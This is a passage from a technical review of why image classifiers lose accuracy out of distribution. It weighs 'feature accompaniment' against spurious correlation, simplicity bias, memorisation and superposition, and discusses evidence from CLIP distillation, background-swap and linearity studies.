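| Teacher's outputs on original and altered images | 65.1 | 46.1 | 31.8 |

The combination worked much better than either part alone. We would expect this if the student mainly lacks information about how the teacher responds to unfamiliar images. But it is also compatible with accompaniment, because training on varied backgrounds penalises the student for depending on them. Even the best of these students remained 15 to 32 points behind the teacher.

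### What had the teachers already seen?

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of images from the web, which include sketches and paintings. Its students learned from ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. So a sketch may be OOD for the student but not for the teacher.

Zhang and colleagues dismiss this explanation because of an experiment by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They started with about 200 million web images plus ImageNet, and removed the 8.3 million images that were more similar to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet image was. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 50.2% before the removal. The researchers would have expected about 14% from a model trained only on ImageNet with the same ID accuracy.

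Close copies of the test images therefore account for only a small part of CLIP's lead. But the method removed individual images rather than whole styles. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, the method removed similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of other animals and objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have measured CLIP's performance on an unfamiliar style.

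Some of the same researchers later ran that test in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. One training set from the earlier study had been pruned against six test sets at once, but they found that at least 6.4% of it, more than 11 million images, was still renditions. In ImageNet's training set, the share was at least 0.4%.

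They then trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural images and compared it with another trained on an equally large random sample of web images. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural test images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

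When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them but none on natural images. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The researchers conclude that this result directly challenges the earlier study.

The later study reopens a question that Zhang and colleagues had treated as settled, at least for sketches and renditions, which are two of the three test sets on which their students lost the most accuracy. The ResNet students kept 63% to 76% of their teachers' accuracy on these two sets, whereas CLIP trained without renditions kept only about 40% on most rendition test sets. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the experiments use different networks and ways of classifying. Still, the effect of never having trained on renditions is large enough to account for the students' whole loss on these two sets.

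The comparison of teachers with standard models has a related weakness. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, note that ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of ID performance for models trained on other data. When they also accounted for accuracy on test sets that represent those models' training data, CLIP-like models showed smaller gains in effective robustness. Some of the robustness that students seem to lose may therefore be their teachers' ID performance on web images.

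Results on artificial shifts fit this explanation. Zhou and colleagues tested their plain distilled student on ImageNet images repainted in other styles, which they regard as unfamiliar to CLIP as well. The teacher scored 18.5% and the student 16.2%. On images with added blur, noise or snow, the two also had similar error scores, 60.2 and 61.5. The student fell far behind on sketches and renditions, which CLIP had probably trained on, but not on these images. The repainted images are only weak evidence, since both networks did too badly on them for a large gap to be likely.

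Familiarity with sketches explains less about robustness on natural photographs. In the later study, CLIP trained only on natural images was as robust on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2 as CLIP trained on mixed web images. In the earlier one, removing training images similar to those in ObjectNet lowered accuracy on ObjectNet only from 44.0% to 43.7%. Yet the ResNet students of Zhang and colleagues lost 6.6 points on ObjectNet and 13.5 on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A loss may be inflated, because the dataset's makers selected images for the errors they caused, and a ResNet trained on ImageNet photographs is likely to make some of the same errors.

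The loss on ObjectNet is therefore the hardest to attribute to the teacher's experience with particular styles or near-copies. Feature accompaniment could cause it, but so could the greater variety of photographs in CLIP's training data or spurious correlations between objects and their usual surroundings.

Two further experiments could separate these causes. The first would distil a teacher trained only on natural images, using ImageNet photographs. If students do worse than their teacher on renditions because the teacher is familiar with them, most of that gap should disappear, since neither network would have trained on renditions.

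The second would apply the fixed-pattern test for accompaniment to distillation. Researchers would add the pattern to every image the student receives but compute the teacher's outputs from the clean images. The pattern would not help predict the target, and the teacher's earlier training could not affect the comparison between students trained with different pattern strengths.

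## How does it differ from spurious correlation and other accounts of feature learning?

Spurious correlation and accompaniment can put weight on the same background feature at the same time. A simplified calculation, which does not come from any of the papers, shows how much each contributes. As in the earlier worked example, a neuron is active with probability *p* on its own class and *q* on the other, the classes are equally common, and the loss is above zero on every example. This time the background feature has an average strength of *s* in the neuron's own class and *t* in the other. In units of 1/*m*, the push on the background weight is (*p* · *s* − *q* · *t*)/2, which is the sum of

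- a correlation part, (*p* + *q*) · (*s* − *t*)/4
- an accompaniment part, (*p* − *q*) · (*s* + *t*)/4

The correlation part is zero when the feature is equally strong in both classes. The accompaniment part is zero when the neuron is equally active on both classes, or when the feature averages zero over the whole dataset.

Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels, and grass has an average strength of 0.8 in the cow photographs and 0.2 in the camel photographs.

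| Neuron | Correlation part | Accompaniment part | Total push on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow neuron, fully selective | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Camel neuron, fully selective | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Cow neuron, linear | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Camel neuron, linear | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |

The correlation part has opposite signs in the cow and camel neurons, so grass pushes the network's prediction towards cow. The accompaniment part has the same sign in both, so grass strengthens the response of both groups and its absence weakens them. If we balanced the photographs so that grass had an average strength of 0.5 in each class, the correlation part would vanish, but the accompaniment part in the selective neurons would stay at 0.25. Zhang and colleagues state that their results also hold when some background features are correlated with the label.

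The table below compares accompaniment with other accounts of how networks learn or combine features.

| Account | What happens | Does the background predict the label? | Is a non-linearity necessary? | Would balancing the background across classes help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The network learns a background feature because it predicts the label in training | Yes | No | Yes |
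| Simplicity bias | The network learns an easy feature before a harder one, or instead of it | Yes, if the easy feature is in the background | Only to learn a non-linear core feature | Yes |
| Accompaniment | Neurons that respond mainly to one class learn its background along with its core features | No | Yes, if the classes are equally common | No |
| Memorisation | The network links a detail of one training example to that example's label | Only in that example | No | Little, but more examples would |
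| Superposition | Features share neurons because there are more features than neurons | Not necessarily | Yes, in the standard toy model | No, but a wider network would |

### Studies of natural backgrounds

Natural backgrounds do predict labels. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and removed the objects from the images. Networks trained on the remaining backgrounds classified about 40% to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

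They also cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from either another image of the same class or an image of a random class. The table shows the percent accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |

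Xiao and colleagues measure how much a network depends on the background by the difference between the last two rows, which is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Over all the networks they tested, this difference was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes.

The ImageNet network lost more accuracy, 13.9 points, when the new background still came from the right class. Little of that loss comes from breaking the link between background and class, although a background from a photo of a different kind of dog may lack some helpful detail. Rough edges around the pasted objects probably explain part of the loss, which is why Xiao and colleagues use the same-class images as their baseline. Accompaniment could also contribute, because the new background can change a neuron's pre-activation even if it suits the class.

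The kind of error a network makes better distinguishes spurious correlation from accompaniment. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. With the most misleading insect background, a ResNet-50 classified up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects. Spurious correlation explains these errors well, since the network has learned to associate such backgrounds with insects. Accompaniment alone would weaken the neurons for the right class without favouring the class of the new background.

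The network classified about 35% of the original images correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. It also failed on some of these images when shown only the background, so it needed the object and the background together. Coupling could produce such cases, but so could two weak clues that are sufficient only in combination.

Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, tested 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet images. When they covered the object with a white patch, a ResNet-18 still classified 0.89% of the images correctly, and a much larger network classified 5.88%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. They then kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture, which lowered accuracy considerably. The stronger networks were more accurate from the background alone but lost less accuracy when it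 changed. A network's accuracy from the background alone is therefore a poor measure of how much it depends on the background, though stronger networks also recognise objects better, which may hide some of that dependence.

The same study tested two other photograph collections. On VOC12, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% with white backgrounds and to 46% with textures. On Caltech101, it fell from 94% to 85% with white backgrounds and to 74% with textures. Both replacements remove the clue that the original background gave to the class, so losing that clue cannot explain why textures reduced accuracy more. A texture may be evidence for another class, which would again be spurious correlation, or it may change the neurons' pre-activations in a way that weakens their response to the object.

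Comparing several neutral backgrounds could help separate these causes. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) includes control images in which objects appear on uniform black, uniform white or random noise. All three remove the usual surroundings, but they change the brightness in different directions. Under accompaniment, a network trained mostly on bright backgrounds should lose more accuracy on black than on white. This result would still need careful interpretation, because a dark animal is also harder to see against black.

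We can't separate correlation from accompaniment using natural images, because almost every real background is more common with some classes than others and also has an average strength above zero. Replacing the background therefore changes the effect of both parts of the push at once. In the cow and camel example, we can recover each part from the weights of the two selective neurons, 0.40 and 0.10. The correlation part is half their difference, and the accompaniment part is half their sum. We can't do this in a deep network trained on photographs, because we don't know which direction represents grass.

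Breaking the correlation in the training data is the next best option. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images that placed objects on backgrounds from random classes. On test images with random-class backgrounds, it was 17.3 points more accurate than a network trained on the original images, and it scored only 15% on backgrounds alone. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets that kept the right object, including one with black backgrounds.

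The background was nearly independent of the label in this training set, so a strong accompaniment effect might have caused a clear drop in performance on black backgrounds. The lack of such a drop counts against a large effect in this setting. But the theory predicts a large push only on features with a high average strength, and the training backgrounds were so varied that few features can have been present in most of them. Testing on black also removes the background instead of reversing it.

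### How networks learn shortcuts

A network can learn both a spurious feature and the core feature. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* for a two-layer convolutional network with a linear activation function. In their data, a core feature agrees with the label at the same rate in every environment, while a spurious feature agrees with it at a rate that varies between environments. If the spurious feature agrees with the label more often than the core feature on average in training, the network learns both but increases the weight on the spurious feature faster at every step.

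In their simulation, the core feature agrees with the label 75% of the time, and the spurious feature agrees 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. At the start of training, the push on each feature is proportional to its rate of agreement minus its rate of disagreement, so a feature that agreed half the time would get no push. The difference is 0.5 for the core feature and averages 0.7 for the spurious one.

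Adding a ReLU would not by itself produce accompaniment for such a feature, because its average is zero.

Simplicity bias can make a network prefer a spurious feature to a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on data with a hard feature that matched the label 90% of the time and an easy one whose reliability they varied. The networks preferred the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. The easy feature was linear, while the hard one was an XOR or parity, which a network cannot compute from any single input.

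Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied how a shortcut slows the learning of a core feature. They built both features from parities, which depend on whether the number of −1s among certain inputs is even or odd. Parities over more inputs are harder to learn, so the researchers could set each feature's difficulty. Simpler shortcuts and stronger correlations both delayed learning of the core feature, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature did so.

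The delay arises because a network that has learned the shortcut already has a low loss on most examples, and examples with a low loss contribute little to the gradient. Under simplifying assumptions, Qiu and colleagues show that the push on the core weights falls to a fraction

4 · *r* · (1 − *r*)

of its usual size, where *r* is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. The fraction is 0.36 when *r* is 0.9 and about 0.04 when *r* is 0.99. Even at 0.99, their network eventually learned the core feature fully, given a continuing supply of new examples.

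When *r* is 0.5, the shortcut does not predict the label and the fraction is 1. A background feature that is independent of the label therefore causes no delay of this kind, though the network can still give it weight through accompaniment.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, proves a more extreme version of this delay. Neither bit in the XOR task predicts the label alone, so training initially strengthens the core feature less than the shortcut, by a factor of about the square root of the input dimension. The shortcut's weight then grows exponentially. Once it is large, the loss on most examples is small, which exponentially reduces the growth of the core weights.

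LaBonte and Muthukumar write that training "couples" the two features, meaning that a large weight on one slows the growth of the other. This differs from coupling within one pre-activation. In some of the XOR simulations, the features ended up in separate neurons. With 100 input dimensions, ten neurons and a weaker correlation than the theorem requires, the neurons with large core weights had small shortcut weights, and vice versa.

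Qiu and colleagues found a similar separation in their parity networks. The XOR simulations show no mixing of the kind that accompaniment produces, probably because their shortcut is +1 or −1 equally often. In the calculation at the start of this section, that makes *s* = −*t* and the accompaniment part zero.

The image experiments of Qiu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with strong mixing. They retrained the output layer of image classifiers twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and found that few neurons had large weights both times. This suggests that the last hidden layer kept the features fairly separate. But an output layer can favour different neurons for the two tasks even if each neuron contains some of both features, so the result limits how strong the mixing can be but doesn't rule out mixing.

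### Memorising single examples

A network can also learn an uninformative background by memorising it. Suppose one photograph of a cow contains a pattern of pebbles that appears in no other training image. The network can lower its loss on that photograph by linking that pattern to the label "cow", although pebbles have nothing to do with cows in general.

Bombari and Mondelli analyse this kind of memorisation in two simplified models. One is a network with a frozen random hidden layer. The other is neural tangent kernel regression, which approximates a very wide network whose weights barely move during training. They show that how strongly a model memorises a pattern depends on the product of two quantities:

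- **Stability:** how much the model's output on the example changes if we leave that example out of training.
- **Feature alignment:** how closely the model's internal response to the pattern alone resembles its response to the whole example.

A model that generalises well depends less on any single example, so it memorises less.

The red border behaves differently because every picture has it. Removing one picture from a training set of 10,000 removes only about one part in 10,000 of the border's influence, whereas removing the only photograph with pebbles removes the link to pebbles completely. The border also gives no way to identify a particular picture or its label. A larger training set reduces memorisation, but the border's weight grows even in the theory of Zhang and colleagues, which assumes fresh examples at every step.

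Accompaniment also requires the hidden weights to change, because the background features build up there. A model with a frozen hidden layer can still memorise through its output weights, but it cannot show this kind of accompaniment.

Xiao and colleagues trained networks on real images, varying the size of the training set by a factor of 16, and found that the difference in accuracy between same-class and random-class backgrounds barely changed. Memorisation, unlike a correlation or a feature that all examples share, should weaken as the training set grows, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of that difference.

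### Does training suppress irrelevant features?

Hermann and Lampinen measured how much two kinds of convolutional network suppress irrelevant features. They trained each network to classify images by shape, texture or colour, which varied independently, and then used linear probes to decode the other two features from its later layers. The probes were generally less accurate than probes of an untrained network, but more accurate than the 14.3% expected from guessing.

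A neuron can show this suppression and still gain weight on the irrelevant feature. Suppose it has become selective for triangles, and the training images come in seven equally common colours. Each colour appears in a seventh of the triangles, so training adds the same amount to the neuron's weight on each colour, say 0.3. Every image has exactly one colour, so colour always adds about 0.3 to the pre-activation, and the neuron's output barely depends on which colour is present.

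This neuron's remaining colour information comes from small differences between its starting weights, which become harder to detect as its response to shape grows. The probe result would then look like suppression, even though the neuron depends on a familiar colour being present. Its response to a grey triangle would lack the extra 0.3.

Hermann and Lampinen's design could test for this dependence, because they held some values of the irrelevant features out of training. For example, if a network is trained to classify shapes, certain colours might appear only in validation. Accompaniment predicts that the network should do worse on shapes in those colours than on new images in familiar colours.

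Later work suggests caution in interpreting measures of how strongly a network represents a feature, because they can differ between features the network has learned equally well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output two independent features of the same input. The easy one was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was the parity of four other bits. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training on the hard feature first reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

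A feature can therefore dominate a representation without mattering more to the network's outputs. Conversely, a border with the same strength in every image could have large weights and still account for none of the variation that Lampinen and colleagues measure, because they first subtract the average representation. They studied only features that the network had to output, so their results do not directly show what happens to useless backgrounds.

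### Are the core features already good enough?

Several researchers argue that standard training already learns the features needed for OOD generalisation. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) report a simple experiment suggesting that the weak point is the linear classifier on top of the features. Their findings imply that retraining only this last layer on a small amount of data from the new distribution gives excellent performance. Qiu and colleagues describe similar work by Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in which networks learned the core features despite a spurious correlation, as long as the correlation was not perfect.

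The work of Rosenfeld and colleagues agrees with feature accompaniment that networks learn the core features. In the theory of Zhang and colleagues, a selective neuron has as much core weight as background weight, up to logarithmic factors. Rosenfeld and colleagues count the core features as learned if a suitable linear classifier can recover the label from the representation. This can be true even if the representation also contains the background and the original classifier depends on it.

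The finding of Rosenfeld and colleagues conflicts only with the severe form of coupling, in which a changed background silences the neurons and no output layer can recover the label. If retraining the last layer works well on images from the new distribution, enough neurons must still respond to the core features there. The finding is therefore evidence against widespread silencing in the networks they studied, but it is compatible with a milder effect, in which the background lowers the neurons' outputs and a new output layer compensates.

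Zhang and colleagues conclude instead from their distillation experiments that good representations are hard to learn even when a teacher supplies them. But some of the students' poor OOD scores may be due to the probes, which were trained on ID data. Fitting new probes for the teacher and the student on labelled OOD images would help to distinguish these explanations. If the student then matched the teacher, its representation would already have contained the necessary information. If it still scored lower, either training had failed to capture that information or the shift had destroyed it.

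### Superposition

A neuron can respond to several unrelated features simply because the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. This is called superposition, and the best-known study of it is *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage and colleagues (2022). For example, two neurons can represent three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart. Each feature contributes −0.5 along each of the other two directions. A ReLU can remove this interference when only one feature is present, so the arrangement works well for features that rarely occur together.

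Accompaniment does not depend on a shortage of neurons. The theory of Zhang and colleagues assumes that the number of neurons is at least proportional to the number of features, and their simulation used 256 neurons for 64 features.

Superposition suits features that are usually absent, whereas feature accompaniment pushes a network most strongly to learn features that are nearly always present.

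Widening the network should therefore affect superposition and accompaniment differently. With more neurons, fewer features have to share a neuron, so superposition should decrease. In accompaniment, each additional neuron receives the same kind of push, and the ratio of background push to core push, (*p* − *q*)/(*p* + *q*) in the balanced example, does not depend on the number of neurons.

Superposition and accompaniment may both occur in the same deep network. A neuron might respond to both cows and grass because of either effect, or because cows are often found in pastures. To tell these causes apart, researchers could train networks of several widths on data where grass is equally common with every animal. This would remove the correlation between cows and grass, so if neurons still responded to both as the networks grew wider, that would suggest accompaniment.

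## Does diverse pre-training remove the problem, and does fine-tuning bring it back?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pre-training on a sufficiently diverse dataset "linearizes" background features rather than removing them. In a linearised representation, each feature has its own direction, so a change in the background moves every image's representation the same way. A simple classifier can then ignore that direction. They support the conjecture with preliminary experiments and leave a proof to future work.

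### How linearising a feature would undo coupling

An example invented for this report shows the difference. A network represents each image as a point with two coordinates, a core part and a background part. The core part is 0.6 for positive examples and −0.6 for negative ones, and the background part is 0.5 in training.

In a coupled representation, the two numbers are the outputs of two ReLU neurons, one for each class. The first outputs ReLU(core + background) and the second ReLU(−core + background). In a linearised representation, the two numbers are the core part and the background part.

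| Background part | Coupled, positive | Coupled, negative | Linearised, positive | Linearised, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (training) | (1.1, 0) | (0, 1.1) | (0.6, 0.5) | (−0.6, 0.5) |
| −0.5 | (0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | (0.6, −0.5) | (−0.6, −0.5) |
| −0.7 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.6, −0.7) | (−0.6, −0.7) |

In the coupled representation, weakening the background moves positive examples left along the horizontal axis and negative examples down the vertical axis. Both end up at the origin, where no classifier can separate them. In the linearised representation, the same change moves both classes straight down. They stay 1.2 apart, so a vertical line between them classifies every example correctly.

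The two directions don't have to be perpendicular. A classifier can still avoid the background unless the two directions coincide.

The classifier also has to learn to ignore the background. The theory's result for linear networks applies to a linear classifier on a linearised representation, so with balanced classes the classifier gains almost no weight on a background that is independent of the label. If the background predicts the label in training, the classifier will use it, however cleanly the representation separates the background from other features. Linearisation would therefore protect against feature accompaniment but not against spurious correlation.

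### The PACS test

Zhang and colleagues tested the conjecture on PACS, which contains seven kinds of object in four domains. They trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way on the photographs, paintings and cartoons, and kept the sketches as OOD data. They froze two CLIP models and trained a linear probe on each, using the same three domains. They also trained a linear classifier on each network's representations to predict each image's domain instead of its object.

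| Network | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Domain-classification error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 99.68 | 91.59 | 0.06 |
| CLIP-RN50 | 97.35 | 85.67 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 99.28 | 76.47 | 1.02 |

The easier it was to read the domain from a network's representations, the better the network did on sketches. ID accuracy doesn't explain this ranking, since CLIP-RN50 scored 1.9 points lower than the standard network on ID images but 9.2 points higher on sketches.

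However, the domain was easy to identify from the representations of all three networks. Out of 1,000 images, the domain classifier would get about ten wrong with the standard network and two with CLIP-RN50. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the representations in two dimensions, the training and test domains looked mixed for the standard network but separate for CLIP. Such a plot shows only the two directions in which the representations vary most, so it can leave out a difference that a linear classifier finds easily.

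A low domain error also does not show that a representation is linearised. In the coupled example, the two numbers add up to 1.1 with the training background and to 0 when the background part is −0.7, so a linear classifier can identify the background every time, even though the classes have become indistinguishable. A more direct test would check whether changing from photographs to sketches moves the representations of dogs, guitars and houses by the same amount in the same direction.

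Three models are also too few to settle the conjecture. Even if domain error had nothing to do with OOD accuracy, they would have a one in six chance of falling in this order. The CLIP models differ from the standard network in their training set, which was far larger and probably included sketches, and in their objective, which was to match images with captions. Their weights also stayed fixed, while the standard network's adapted to PACS. The better CLIP model has a different architecture from the other two networks. To isolate the effect of diversity, researchers would have to train one architecture with one objective on datasets that differ only in diversity.

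Existing theory may already explain part of the result. Zhang and colleagues cite work on contrastive learning, which trains a network to give matching inputs similar representations and other inputs different ones. That work shows how contrastive learning can separate domain from class if the training data include unlabelled images from the new domain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CLIP achieves something similar without explicit training on the new domain. But if CLIP's web images included many sketches, its training data may meet that condition too.

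### Denser activation

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP-RN50 with the student that had learned to copy it. They reasoned that if features are not coupled, different features will activate different neurons, so each image should activate more neurons. They computed the average activation of each neuron in the first residual block, an early group of layers. CLIP's activations were considerably denser than the student's, even on ordinary ImageNet images, where the two networks were about equally accurate.

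The result fits the conjecture but could have other causes. CLIP trained on more varied images, so it may have learned more features, whether coupled or not. The size of an activation is also partly arbitrary, because doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doubles its activation without changing the network's output. And early layers mostly respond to simple patterns such as edges, so their activations are weak evidence of whether the final representation separates objects from backgrounds.

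### Separate representations of objects and backgrounds

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), Gandelsman and colleagues split CLIP's image representation into a sum of contributions from individual image patches, layers and attention heads, which are the units that combine information from different patches. They found that many heads specialise in one property of the image. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP may represent different properties in a decoupled way, but note that nobody has established a rigorous connection to linear features.

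Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a sum of contributions is not in itself evidence of linearised features. The heads' specialisation is more informative, but each head's contribution is a non-linear function of the whole image, so a head that specialises in shape could still respond more weakly to a cow when the background changes.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, directly tested whether separate representations help. They pasted objects from ten classes onto ten kinds of background, either plain colours or scenes. Each class appeared on its usual background in 70% to 100% of the training images, depending on the dataset. They trained 340 models with various methods and settings, then tested each model OOD on clear objects against unusual backgrounds and, separately, on blurred or otherwise corrupted objects against their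 usual backgrounds.

Models that did better on one test generally did worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 for colours and −0.88 for scenes. A network that ignores the background works well when the background is new, but it can't use a desk to identify the blurred keyboard on it.

Ying and colleagues call a representation factorised if objects and backgrounds occupy different sets of directions. One of their measures is

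factorisation = 1 − (variance from object changes within the background directions) / (total variance from object changes)

One factorisation measure equals 1 when changing the object leaves the background part of the representation unchanged. In-distribution accuracy and the training method together explained 51% of the variation in average out-of-distribution accuracy for colours and 70% for scenes. Adding the factorisation measures raised these figures to 93% for colours and 84% for scenes.

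They then intervened on ten models trained on scenes, rotating the object directions in the last hidden layer toward the background directions and keeping the original output layer. Factorisation fell by 86%, accuracy on unusual backgrounds fell by 18%, and accuracy on corrupted objects rose by 6%. In another intervention, they shrank the background part of the representation by a factor of 64 and refitted the output layer. This raised accuracy on unusual backgrounds by only 0.35 points.

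The rotation supports one half of the conjecture, that a simple classifier copes better with new backgrounds when the representation separates backgrounds from objects. It tests overlap between directions, not coupling, because no ReLU comes after the last hidden layer. The backgrounds also predicted the label in training, which is why mixing them with the objects helped on corrupted images. Testing the other half, that diverse training produces such representations, requires different experiments.

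### Does variety in the training data produce linear representations?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the diversity of the training data while controlling its quantity. They trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights to name two properties of an image, such as colour and shape, and left some combinations out of training. Showing the networks up to four times as many images of the same few combinations barely helped, and accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% on new ones. Showing them more combinations did help:

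| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of probes trained on all combinations | Network's accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets |

The representation was strongly linear only in the last range, meaning it was close to a sum of one part for the colour and one for the shape. In the middle range, probes could read both properties perfectly, but the network still misclassified many new combinations. So a probe can read a property easily even when the property is not linearised, which is the weakness of the domain classifier in the PACS test.

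A linear representation generalises well because it allows a kind of arithmetic. If the representation of a cow on grass is a cow part plus a grass part, then

cow on sand = cow on grass − camel on grass + camel on sand

A classifier that handles the three combinations on the right has enough information to classify the fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the parts are also linearly independent, apart from one unavoidable overlap, two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that is correct on all the other combinations.

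These experiments support the link between diversity and linearity, but the networks were trained to predict both properties. The images also varied in ways the networks were not trained to predict, such as position, and the linearity scores do not cover that variation. In feature accompaniment, the background is like position because it has no label of its own. CLIP is an intermediate case, since a caption such as "a cow on a beach" makes the background part of the training task. A background that is irrelevant to a later classification task may therefore have been useful in pre-training.

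Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, give a theoretical reason why a variety of tasks could have this effect. All three also worked on the original theory of accompaniment. In their model, hidden variables with values of +1 or −1 generate the data, and a network solves many tasks using one shared representation. The complexity of a solution depends on its degree, the largest number of variables it multiplies together.

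For example, let *A* be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let *G* be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A network could represent an image by *A* and *G*, or by *A* and the product *A* · *G*, which shows whether the animal is in its usual surroundings. Both contain the same information. With *A* and *G*, the network can read off the surroundings directly but needs a product to tell whether they suit the animal. With *A* and *A* · *G*, it can read off whether they suit the animal but needs a product to identify the surroundings. If the training tasks depend on each equally often, neither representation is better. If they depend on the surroundings more often, *A* and *G* is simpler overall.

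Zhang, Chen and Chen prove a general version of this. If the tasks are even slightly biased towards simple functions of the hidden variables, then as the number of tasks grows, the least complex solution represents each variable separately, up to its sign and the order of the variables. For a single task, building such a representation never makes the solution less complex. They describe the result as a Boolean version of linear representations.

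As in the conjecture, the representation keeps variables that a given task doesn't need. But the theorem assumes that training finds the least complex solution, whereas accompaniment arises from the steps that SGD takes. The theorem also requires some tasks whose target is a single hidden variable, though the researchers suspect that this condition is often unnecessary.

### How linear are existing pre-trained models?

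Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, measured linearity in many versions of CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model) and DINO, which learns from images without captions. They used image collections that systematically combine properties such as shape, size and colour. The score is

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the best sum of parts) / (total variation)

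so a perfectly linearised representation scores 1. The pre-trained models scored 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Directions for different properties were also closer to perpendicular than in an untrained network, with an average similarity of about 0.1 instead of 0.32, where 0 means perpendicular.

The researchers trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Models with greater linearity, measured by *R*², were more accurate on all three collections. This result covers far more models than the PACS test, but it is still a correlation between models that differ in many ways.

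They also prove that, under strict conditions, linearity is necessary. The proof covers properties with two values and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on a fixed representation. It assumes that the classifier is right on every combination of values and gives exactly the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on. The representation must then be a sum of parts, with perpendicular directions for different properties. They call the requirement of identical probabilities an idealisation, so a model whose representation is not perfectly linear can still generalise well in practice.

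Scores of 0.4 to 0.6 are compatible with substantial coupling. The coupled example at the start of this section, with background parts of 0.5 and −0.7, scores 0.67, or 0.75 after the rescaling that Uselis and colleagues use to give all directions equal variance. So a representation in which the background can completely switch off both neurons would score higher than these models. The comparison is rough because real images combine many more properties, but current evidence supports only partial linearisation.

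### Fine-tuning on a narrower task

Fine-tuning trains a pre-trained network further, usually on a smaller and more uniform dataset. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a network on its own tissue slides, using the same stain throughout. The stain is in every slide and may not help to tell healthy tissue from tumours, so it meets the conditions for accompaniment.

A pre-trained network may already contain neurons that are active only on tumours. From the first update, these neurons' weight on the stain could grow as fast as their weight on the core features.

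However, a good pre-trained network may need only a few updates. If only a tenth of the examples have a hinge loss above zero, both kinds of weight grow only about a tenth as fast. Fine-tuning could therefore bring coupling back, but how much depends on how far the weights have to move. If we train only a linear probe and freeze the rest of the network, the hidden features do not change.

*Gradient Canonicalization*, a paper submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies a related effect. It is listed on the CV of Tianren Zhang, one of the researchers behind the original theory. According to its one-sentence summary, neuron selectivity can induce "spurious gradient updates" when researchers fine-tune foundation models, which are large pre-trained models for general use, and the paper provides an effective fix. This fits the mechanism closely, but the summary gives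 no measurements, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

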